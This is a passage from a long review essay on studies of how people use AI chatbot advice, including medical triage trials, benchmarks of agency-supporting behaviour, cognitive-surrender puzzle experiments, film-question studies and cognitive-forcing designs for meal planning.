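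Two conversations about the subarachnoid haemorrhage show how much an omission could matter. Both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The user who got the right advice had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. The other user left out that detail, although it was in the scenario. They had no reason to know it was important, and a doctor would have asked about it. Reuters, in a report that ran as Newsmax's *Study* (2026), contrasted one user's "worst headache ever" with the other's "terrible" headache, as if the choice of adjective had changed the advice.

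Users were less responsible for some errors. In two conversations, the chatbot started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In another, it focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. The chatbot also gave one user part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

The second loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. People named a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations where one came up, assuming every correct answer came from a chatbot. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that people wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant trusted an answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".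 In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who worked on the trial adds that people did not always notice or remember the diagnosis when they answered.

A rough calculation suggests that this second loss matters more. It assumes that users accept a relevant condition half the time a chatbot mentions one. If the chatbots had asked all the right questions and mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, just under half of users would have named one, about the same as the control group using search engines. If the chatbots had mentioned relevant conditions only as often as they did, but clearly enough for 90% of users to accept them, 62% of users would have named one. Improving only the chatbot's ability to take a medical history would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

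### How far the findings reach

The trial measured people's conclusions more closely than their reasoning. Participants explained their choices, but Bean and colleagues scored those explanations only for the names of conditions. Someone who wrote that a sudden, severe headache could be dangerous and chose to go to hospital would have made the right choice for a good reason but scored nothing for conditions. Copying "meningitis" from the chatbot without knowing what it was would have earned full marks. Participants also took no unassisted test afterwards, so the trial cannot show whether using a chatbot taught them anything about judging symptoms.

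Participants tended to rate their confidence higher when they were right, but their opinions of the chatbots matched their performance less well. People who had used GPT-4o named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, yet they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

Another limitation is that participants were role-playing. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on evaluating medical AI at Stanford, said in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people might use a chatbot differently when asking about their own health. Real patients can press on the sore place and may be frightened enough to ask more questions. But they have no written list of symptoms, so the trial may have made the task easier. The control group was role-playing too, so role-playing cannot explain why that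 group was better at identifying conditions unless it hampers chatbot users more than people who search the web.

The objection that the trial's models are old is harder to dismiss. Citing internal data, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNA that the company's current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial. The GP in Business Standard answers this kind of objection by saying that studies of newer models for triage (sorting patients by urgency) suggest the same problems remain. Neither claim shows what would happen if the trial were repeated today. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

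Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for a larger trial that used slightly newer models. It ran from April to July 2025 with 6,360 people. Each participant read one of 48 scenarios and made a first guess, then consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. The first guess lets researchers calculate the reliance ratios, which was not possible in Bean's trial. The registry entry describes the design but gives no results, and it lists exclusions that could bias the comparison. The researchers exclude chatbot users who finish in under six minutes and search engine users who finish in under three, so someone who takes four minutes is counted only in the search engine group. They also exclude anyone who answers "don't know".

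The Bean trial also gave all its chatbot users similar chat windows, so it cannot show which changes to the interface or dialogue would have helped. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Google researchers Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a chatbot, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash, among people who wanted to prepare for a real medical appointment. One version had minimal instructions. The other, a structured version, asked about the person's situation, then told them what to expect at the visit, explained medical terms and helped them draw up questions for the doctor, in that order. Clinicians who did not know the study's design judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations and 50.6% of the others. Among patients who answered a survey, 73.8% of those who had a structured conversation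 felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who had an ordinary one.

That is good evidence, from patients with real concerns, that the order of a dialogue can matter even when the model stays the same. But Tan and colleagues did not test what the patients had understood, and every group had a chatbot, so nobody knows whether the patients would have prepared just as well with a search engine. The clinicians' and patients' ratings were also not significantly correlated, so a conversation that left a patient feeling ready was not reliably one that a doctor would rate highly.

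*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an earlier Google study, has a similar gap. People tried a chatbot that showed its answer in one column and questions about their circumstances in another, and they found it more helpful and better tailored to them than an ordinary chatbot. Their approval does not show that the questions led to better decisions, since the users of GPT-4o in the Bean trial liked their chatbot too.

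The closest test of a remedy is under way in Pakistan. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a trial with 220 people that began recruiting in July 2026. It compares a standard chatbot with one that must ask about the user's history before it suggests anything, and must then list the possible conditions, how likely each is and where to seek care. The questions address what people leave out, and the list addresses their difficulty in choosing among suggestions. Because the trial introduces both at once, a success would not show which one mattered. That would require two more groups, one with only the questions and one with only the list. Like Bean's trial, this one uses GPT-4o, which makes the two easier to compare but makes the results less informative about current models.

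### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether a benchmark could have predicted their results. They took 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, which is built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with its users' performance. The models usually passed, and in 56 of 60 comparisons they did better on the exam questions than their users did in the trial. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. Across the scenarios, exam scores and users' results were largely unrelated. Some of this may be noise, since there were only six questions about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage, but a larger sample would not have fixed the main problem, which is that a model can do well on the exam while its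 users do badly.

The exam tests only whether the model can pick the right answer from a list, after the exam's author has chosen the relevant symptoms and described them in medical language. A patient has to choose what to mention, put it into words, work out which part of the reply is important and decide where to go for care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague or misframed worry and a description that a clinician can use. A model's score on prepared cases doesn't measure whether it can help someone across that gap.

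Simulated patients should do better, because they hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the scenario, told it to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms, and relayed messages between it and the chatbot until it answered the two questions. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7%.

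The simulation reproduced some of the loss, since the simulated patients' 60.7% was far below what the models achieved with the full scenario. But real people did much worse, and the simulation was a poor guide to which scenarios they would find hard. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on the course of action in one scenario than in another, people scored only about 10 points higher. On identifying conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. Simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

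A language model that plays a patient has read the scenario accurately and can restate it clearly, so it rarely makes the omissions that keep real users from getting the right answer. Simulated users often have this weakness. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which they were more predictable, cooperative and well organised than real people.

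Similar discrepancies occur outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback, and more capable models were not necessarily better at imitating people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used shopping tasks from the same benchmark and found that a system's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so developers who relied on them would know least about how well the system served those users.

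A developer could improve the simulation by instructing the simulated patient to leave out symptoms and misremember replies. But the developer would first need records of real people using the system to know which symptoms people leave out and how often.

### Scoring support for agency with no user present

Besides medical knowledge, researchers can benchmark whether a model behaves in ways that ought to support the user's thinking. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test six such behaviours in *HumanAgencyBench*: asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, respecting users' unusual values and declining to act as a partner or personal adviser. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. This is broader than epistemic agency, but most of the six behaviours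 are relevant to how users form their beliefs.

GPT-4.1, rather than real users, writes the test messages. It produces 3,000 candidates for each behaviour and rates their quality, and a program selects 500 varied ones from the best 2,000. The model under test replies to each message, and another model, o3, marks the reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault. In one message, a simulated student asks why adjusted R-squared, a measure of fit, keeps falling as variables are added to a regression, and wants guidance without a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked the student to consider what the measure penalises, suggested an experiment with random variables, and scored ten. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer outright and scored zero.

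Across 25 models the average scores were low, from 24.2% for asking clarifying questions to 42.1% for respecting unusual values. But the newest models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, while twelve older models scored under 10%. A repeat of the Bean trial might therefore turn out differently, since a chatbot that asks when the headache began is less likely to send a patient with a brain haemorrhage to bed. Asking questions would help only with the first loss, though, and only if models do it reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% on clarifying questions, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, even a request to act as a helpful assistant.

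The limits of such a test are clearest with important decisions. Many of its messages resemble one that Ruth, the lab technician from the first section, might have sent about leaving her job. The typical reply hesitated, then recommended something anyway. A reply that left the choice to her would score better, but she might still forget her pension. A reply that recommended staying and mentioned in passing that she should check when her pension vests could help her more, even if it lost points.

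Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether people agreed with the automated marks. They had 468 online workers rate 900 replies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement with the workers' average was 0.58 for o3's marks, compared with 0.32 between a single worker and the average of the others. The automated marks seem no less reliable than one person's opinion. But the workers were rating replies to someone else's invented question, not using those replies to make a decision.

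Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their test messages are all in English, and because each stands alone, they cannot show what happens over a long conversation. They also accept that an experienced user may prefer a direct answer, with its assumptions stated, to another question. They discourage developers from treating the scores as targets and call for randomised trials of the behaviours. Churina and colleagues complain more broadly that evaluators measure assistants' capability ever more precisely but pay far less attention to whether assistants support users' own judgment. *HumanAgencyBench* partly corrects this by at least examining the relevant behaviour.

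### The case for output evaluation

Output evaluation is still necessary. The models alone chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, so a user who described everything perfectly and followed the advice exactly would still often have made the wrong choice. Improving the interface would not make that advice good, and measuring its accuracy required no human participants.

Speed is the strongest practical argument for using benchmarks instead of user trials. Trials can cost less than developers might fear. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each came to about £2,900, although the doctors, the software and the analysis would add a good deal to that. But collecting the data took nearly eight weeks, and the models were out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A developer can run the same benchmark on every new version of a model before releasing it and see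 whether a change has made anything worse.

Automated tests are also better at catching rare errors. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a thousand. A trial with 600 conversations has a 55% chance of missing the error (0.999⁶⁰⁰), while 10,000 automated conversations would produce about ten examples without putting anyone at risk. Millions of people ask chatbots about their health, so even an error this rare would reach thousands of them.

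A developer could combine the methods, starting by reading the two headache conversations. The developer could then send the model hundreds of versions of the message, some with the word "suddenly" and some without, and count how often it recommends emergency care or asks how the headache began. If it seldom asks, the developer can change its instructions and rerun the test the same afternoon. A trial would then be needed to find out whether patients answer the question correctly, notice the warning among the chatbot's other suggestions and go to hospital.

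## Quiz experiments: what an always-available AI answer does to judgment

Many people in the medical trial never got a clear answer from their chatbot. In quiz experiments, by contrast, the AI gives one definite answer to a short question, and the researchers control whether that answer is right to see how people respond to it. Two sets of experiments from 2026 work this way, one with reasoning puzzles and the other with questions about films.

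### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, consists of short problems that tempt most people into the same mistake. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The tempting answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *x* is 0.05. Someone who answers "ten cents" probably hasn't added the two prices together, which takes a few seconds.

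The original problems have become so familiar that people may answer correctly from memory, and *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) argues for a measure that fewer people have seen. Researchers often write new versions. One version, in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), concerns an athletics team whose tall members win three times as many medals as its short members. If the team wins 60 medals, how many go to the short members? The tempting answer is 20, but the correct answer is 15.

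Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reworded problems of this kind. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 had a GPT-4o chatbot next to each problem that they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Without those instructions, it would probably have made few mistakes. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reprints results from Hagendorff and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 solved 96% of similar problems and people solved 38%.

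| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

These percentages include problems on which people never opened the chat. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes the 25-point gain and the loss of about 15 points as what happened when participants consulted the AI, but they opened the chat on only slightly more than half of the problems. Seeing a wrong answer had a larger effect than that loss suggests. When the AI was wrong, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of problems and rejected its answer on 20.2% of those. Even if every rejection led to the right solution, they solved at most about 20% of the problems on which they opened the chat. To reach 31.5% overall, they must have solved at least 44% of the others, roughly what people managed without AI. The comparison isn't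 entirely fair, because people may have opened the chat on the problems they found hardest.

Press reports give two rates for following wrong AI advice, both from Shaw and Nave. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, quotes Shaw's figure of about 80% and his explanation that it applies only after people have opened the chat. Ars Technica, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, gives 73.2% right after the total number of trials, which makes it look like a share of all trials. Both rates are shares of the problems where the participant opened the chat and received a wrong answer. The 80% figure (79.8% before rounding) comes from the laboratory experiment, and the 73.2% figure comes from all their data combined. In the laboratory experiment, participants opened the chat on 52.8%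 of the problems for which the AI had a wrong answer ready, so they followed wrong advice on 42% of all such problems (0.528 × 0.798).

The AI did not cause all of those errors either. People working alone got 54% of the problems wrong, and the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people find tempting. Someone who had already thought "ten cents" and then saw the chatbot agree would count as following bad advice. If the people who opened the chat would otherwise have made errors as often as people working alone, the advice raised their error rate by roughly 26 percentage points. Shaw and Nave did not collect first answers, so they can't separate people who changed their minds from people whose mistake the chatbot confirmed.

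Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Part of that increase was justified, because if the AI was right half the time, participants with access solved about 51% of the problems, five points more than those without it. Overconfidence therefore rose from about 20 points to about 26. More worryingly, people showed little sign of knowing when the AI had misled them. In the third experiment, participants reported their confidence after each problem. With AI available, confidence averaged 82% and did not differ reliably between problems the AI got right and those it got wrong, even though people solved 74% of the former and 38% of the latter.

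### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. Everyone could use the chatbot on all problems except one, which served as the baseline. On that problem, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Participants with the time limit opened the chat slightly less often than the others, on 49.9% of problems instead of 53.9%, although Shaw and Nave had expected the limit to make people rely more on the AI.

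Shaw and Nave also report that correct AI advice reduced the harm from time pressure. Under a time limit, accuracy with correct advice fell from 80.0% to 71.3% among participants who used the chat at least twice, while overall accuracy fell from 51.5% to 34.0% among those who used it once or never. But participants chose how much to use the AI, and the heavier users trusted it more and enjoyed effortful thinking less. When Shaw and Nave pooled all their data without dividing participants by use, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both with correct advice and without AI. So the protection may depend on how participants are grouped.

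The third experiment tested a remedy. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned right after each problem whether they had solved it.

| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (one problem each) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
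| Followed wrong advice after opening the chat | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People became much better at telling good advice from bad. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew from about 8 percentage points to 34.5.

Yet the table shows no sign that money and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, compared with working alone. Participants without money or feedback scored about 12 points lower when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. With money and feedback, the difference was about 19 points, because participants could solve many more problems by themselves. Each person contributed only one problem to the no-AI baseline, so it is imprecise and the apparent increase may be due to chance.

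The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Feedback could have helped simply by revealing that this chatbot was wrong about half the time. Users of an ordinary chatbot seldom find out how often it is wrong.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant got the same six questions about films, such as what pet Asenath has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, and could decline to answer. Two of the researchers read every response and counted blanks, random typing and statements like "I don't know" as suspended judgment. They counted a hesitant guess as an answer.

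In Study 1a, people could put each question to a live model, Step 3.5 Flash, which had been nearly always wrong on such details. They suspended judgment on 36% of questions without AI and 6% with it. The tool failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used replies saved from Study 1a, three for each question. In that study, people suspended judgment on 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it.

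Study 2 added confidence ratings and a payment rule for half the participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 3 dropped the confidence ratings and repeated the payment rule before every question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's reply appeared without participants asking for it. The share of wrong answers in this table is 100% minus the other two shares, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

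| | No AI: right / wrong / declined | AI: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 28 / 55 / 17 | 10 / 89 / 1 |
| Study 2, money | 33 / 46 / 21 | 17 / 81 / 2 |
| Study 3, no money | 28 / 41 / 32 | 11 / 88 / 2 |
| Study 3, money | 27 / 32 / 41 | 16 / 76 / 8 |
| Study 4, no money | 27 / 38 / 35 | 7 / 92 / 1 |
| Study 4, money | 27 / 34 / 39 | 14 / 79 / 7 |

In the no-money condition of Study 2, AI access raised the share of wrong answers by about 34 points. Roughly half of these extra wrong answers replaced "I don't know", and the other half replaced right answers. The AI therefore filled gaps in people's knowledge and also led them to give up answers they knew or could have worked out.

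The few right answers from people with AI may not reflect much independent knowledge either. Two of the 18 saved replies, a green turtle and a white football kit, match answers that Marcoccia and colleagues list as acceptable. Someone who copied every reply could therefore have scored up to 11%, and the groups with AI but no money scored between 7% and 11%.

In Study 2 without money, mean confidence on a 100-point scale was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for those with it. Accuracy appears to be the share of all six questions answered correctly, including those that people declined, and people rated their confidence even after writing "I don't know". Over all six questions, the calibration gap (confidence minus accuracy) was 2 points without AI (29.6 − 27.6) and 66 points with it (75.9 − 10.0).

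The first figure is uncertain because it depends on how people who declined to answer rated their confidence. Someone who declined and reported 0% confidence probably meant that they had no answer, while someone who reported 100% may have meant that they were certain they didn't know. If everyone who declined chose 0%, the group without AI was 36% confident in the answers it did give and got 33% of them right, so it was overconfident by about 2 points. If they all chose 100%, the group was only 15% confident in those answers, so it was underconfident by about 18 points. With AI, hardly anyone declined, so the group was overconfident by 65 to 67 points under either assumption.

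### Advice on request and advice by default

Search engines and writing assistants increasingly show AI answers that nobody requested. If people do better when they have to ask for help, designers could improve judgment simply by hiding the answer behind a button. Comparing Study 3 with Study 4 tests this most directly here, and the difference was small. With no money at stake, people declined 2% of questions when they had to ask for advice and 1% when it appeared automatically. With money at stake, the figures were 8% and 7%. Accuracy was two or three points lower when the advice appeared automatically.

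But Marcoccia and colleagues ran these as separate studies and didn't randomly assign people to a display. Without money at stake, participants in Study 3 also pressed the button on 5.27 of the six questions, so they saw nearly as much advice as participants in Study 4. Showing advice by default might matter more where people are less eager to ask for it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, participants left the chat closed almost half the time, perhaps because people can try to reason out a puzzle but can't deduce the colour of a cartoon turtle. Nobody in those experiments saw the answer automatically, so we can't tell how many more people would have followed it if they had.

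Shaw told Dolan that researchers should use a live, optional assistant because they can then observe whether people open it, what they ask and whether they follow its answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to open the chat, but there was no clear evidence that they were better at rejecting a wrong answer once they had seen it. In the pooled data, they were better at it. People who avoid the AI's errors mainly by not asking would lose that protection if its answers appeared automatically.

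### What ten cents changed

Small rewards and penalties led people to request AI advice less often, on 4.93 questions instead of 5.44 in Study 2 and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. Accuracy rose in all three studies for people with AI, by between 5 and 7 points, but only in Study 2 for people without it. The incentives also led people with AI to decline to answer more often in Studies 3 and 4, though still far less often than people without AI.

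Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people suspend judgment more often and that AI access would weaken this effect. That interaction was not statistically significant in any of the three studies. In Study 3, money raised suspension by 8.9 points without AI and by 6.2 points with it. They conclude that AI access and money worked largely independently, but the estimates are too imprecise to support that firmly. The standard error in Study 3 implies a 95% interval from AI weakening the effect of money by about 11 points to strengthening it by about 5, which includes an interaction as large as the effect of money itself.

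Under the payment rule, a right answer wins ten cents and a wrong one loses ten, so answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The average participant in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents under this rule without AI and 36 cents with it, compared with nothing for declining every question.

Answering made sense to the participants, though, given how confident they were. People in Study 2 who had both AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, well above the break-even point. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. An equally good explanation is that the threshold stayed the same and the AI raised their confidence above it.

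If people have become too willing to answer when unsure, a visible "not sure" button or a larger penalty for errors might help. If they are instead too sure of their answers, the interface needs to show them how unreliable the AI is on this kind of question. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by asking everyone for a best guess and a confidence rating before letting them decline to answer. If people with AI declined less often than equally confident people without it, the AI would have lowered the confidence they need before answering.

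### What engineered errors can show

Both teams had the AI give wrong answers much more often than it normally would on these questions, so the raw results don't show whether chatbots do more harm than good in ordinary use.

On the puzzles, AI access raised accuracy by 25.2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If *q* is the share of problems the AI gets right, access has no net effect on accuracy when 25.2*q* = 14.3(1 − *q*), or when *q* is about 36%. As a rough estimate, a chatbot that solved 96% of the problems, as ChatGPT-4 did on the similar set, would raise people's accuracy from 46% to about 69%, assuming they used and followed it as they did in the experiment. This improvement would not necessarily mean that they reasoned better themselves.

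No such calculation is possible for the film questions because no group received good advice, though better chatbots would have given plenty. Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to three other models in July 2026 and printed a sample reply from each. By the paper's list of acceptable answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got at least three. All three were wrong about which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5 said she drives a scooter, Gemini said she has no car of her own, and Claude named a different Toyota.

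A user of one of the better models would have made fewer errors overall, but might have been even less likely to catch the error about Monica, because five good answers are a sensible reason to trust the sixth. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. To find out, researchers could give each group advice of a different known accuracy and compare how often the groups decline to answer the same few questions on which the advice is wrong.

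### Does "cognitive surrender" add anything?

Shaw and Nave interpret their results using their Tri-System Theory, which adds System 3 to fast System 1 and slow System 2 thinking. System 3 is artificial cognition that takes place outside the brain, runs automatically, draws on data and responds to the user. The researchers distinguish cognitive offloading, in which people keep reasoning and use the AI for part of the work, from cognitive surrender, in which people adopt its answer without scrutiny and treat it as their own judgment. Nave told Wharton Executive Education that someone using a calculator delegates a sum but still controls the reasoning, while someone who surrenders lets the AI make the decision and doesn't notice.

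The experiments probably don't support a third system. Systems 1 and 2 are supposed to be ways one mind works, while System 3 is a source of answers outside it. A knowledgeable friend is also an outside source that answers questions. No group in the experiments received the same wrong answers from a person or a printed answer sheet, so the results can't show that people treat AI differently from other confident advice. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, which suggests that AI advice may influence people unusually strongly. But that figure comes from other tasks, and many of their participants had no firm answer of their own to defend.

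Cognitive surrender is a more useful idea than overreliance. Overreliance means following wrong advice, whatever the person was thinking, while surrender means not evaluating the advice, whether it is right or wrong. If Ruth accepts a correct recommendation to join the start-up because it reads well, she has surrendered but not overrelied. The reverse is true of a colleague who carefully checks the same chatbot's claims and is still fooled. Shaw told Dolan that surrender can improve accuracy.

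Shaw and Nave's measure does not capture this distinction. When people opened the chat and the chatbot gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender and rejecting it for the right answer as offloading. Across their data, 73.2% of these cases counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading, and in the other 7.1% people rejected the advice but still got the problem wrong. But someone who ignores "ten cents" and works out "five cents" herself has offloaded nothing, and someone who tries the algebra, makes a slip and agrees with the chatbot has not stopped thinking. The measure also leaves out people who copied a right answer without reading the explanation, although they may have surrendered just as completely.

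A better measure would test what people can do with the answer. After a participant submits 15 for the medal problem, the researchers could close the chat and ask how many medals the short athletes would win if the team won 100. Someone who understood the solution would divide by four again and say 25. The researchers could also ask for a written reason, since Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender will give shorter justifications.

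## A meal-planning experiment: making people think before they accept advice

Doctors used cognitive forcing before AI designers did. Many diagnostic errors happen because a doctor settles on an early impression and puts the evidence together badly, even though she knows enough to get the diagnosis right. Medical schools can warn students about this, but the warning comes long before the decision. Cognitive forcing is used while the doctor is deciding, and can be a checklist, a pause to reconsider called a "diagnostic time-out", or a requirement to rule out an alternative. For example, a doctor who thinks a patient's chest pain is heartburn might have to say why it isn't a heart attack before she sends him home.

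*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the founding study on the subject, applied the idea to AI advice. Other researchers had already delayed an algorithm's advice or made people decide before seeing it. The study compared such steps with the usual remedy for overreliance, which was to have the AI explain itself.

### Six versions of one screen

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a menu of about ten, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second menu. Random guessing would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both choices right 1% of the time.

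The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the next highest, which contained little. On a plate of chicken, rice and carrots, for instance, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots. Participants saw one of these screens:

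- **No AI:** the photo and the two menus.
- **Explanation:** the same, plus a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and its four best replacements, each with an estimate of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour.
- **Uncertainty:** the explanation screen, plus a line giving the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure.
- **On demand:** no advice until the participant clicked a button to see it.
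- **Update:** no advice until the participant had made both choices, which they could then change.
- **Wait:** a message that the AI was processing the image, which stayed up for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.

Buçinca and colleagues count the last three designs as cognitive forcing, though each is supposed to work differently. People who have to click for advice may take more interest in it, and earlier research suggests that people can resist advice they didn't request. People who have already chosen may want to know why the AI disagrees. A wait gives people time to form a guess and compare it with the AI's advice. Each participant used two designs, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

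### Fewer bad answers accepted, but no more right answers overall

The results below combine the two ordinary AI screens into one group and the three forcing screens into another, because the designs within each group did not differ significantly. The no-AI figures for "AI wrong" come from people who judged the same meals without advice.

| | No AI | Explanation or uncertainty | Cognitive forcing |
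|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people with the ordinary screens followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time. Forcing cut this to 48%, but it reversed less than half of the loss in accuracy caused by the bad advice. People in the forcing group found the right ingredient in only 27% of those meals, compared with 49% for people who never saw the advice.

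Forcing did not significantly change overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary screens and 67% with forcing. Because the AI was usually right, this small loss almost cancelled the larger gain on meals where it was wrong. Forcing also made people better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more distrustful of all advice. The gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from about 8 percentage points to about 19.

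Even so, anyone who had accepted every suggestion would have found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, well above either group's score. Rejecting correct advice lowered participants' scores considerably, and making people slower to accept advice doesn't address that problem. The scores for both choices also understate how well people used the AI, because they got credit only for choosing its top-ranked replacement, not its second suggestion.

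The differences between the forcing designs were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. A designer might reasonably expect deciding first to work better than waiting, because it guarantees that the person has an opinion before the advice arrives. In the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, though, deciding first made no clear difference to accuracy.

### Did people dislike what helped them?

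Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least and found most demanding. Other researchers often repeat this as a general rule that designs which make people think will annoy them.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than that suggests. People rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently. The ordinary AI screens scored 3.78 and the forcing screens 3.62, which is not a significant difference, and having no AI scored lowest, at 3.13. People rated the forcing screens as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64), but they did not find the task harder.

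The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlations between ratings and performance, which may reflect differences between people as much as between designs. Someone who trusts the AI will tend to like it and follow its mistakes, whichever design they use. People who liked the system more were also worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was right, which suggests that people who struggled with the task may have been more grateful for help.

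### Who gained

The researchers also split participants at the median score on a short Need for Cognition questionnaire, to see whether forcing mainly helped people who already enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of meals with both choices right from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Only the increase among high scorers was significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

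That warning is reasonable, but the difference is uncertain. A significant gain in one half and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that the gains differ. They differ by six points, with a standard error of roughly four, so chance could easily explain the difference. Both halves improved significantly at finding the right ingredient, and by similar amounts, 21 points in the high half and 17 in the low half.

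Enjoying thought did not protect people from bad advice either. With the ordinary screens, the high half followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time and the low half 50%. The gap was partly due to people in the low half more often choosing a different wrong ingredient. The high half also liked and trusted the forcing screens significantly less than the ordinary ones, while the low half showed no such difference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy thinking less might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it.

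### Why explanations often fail

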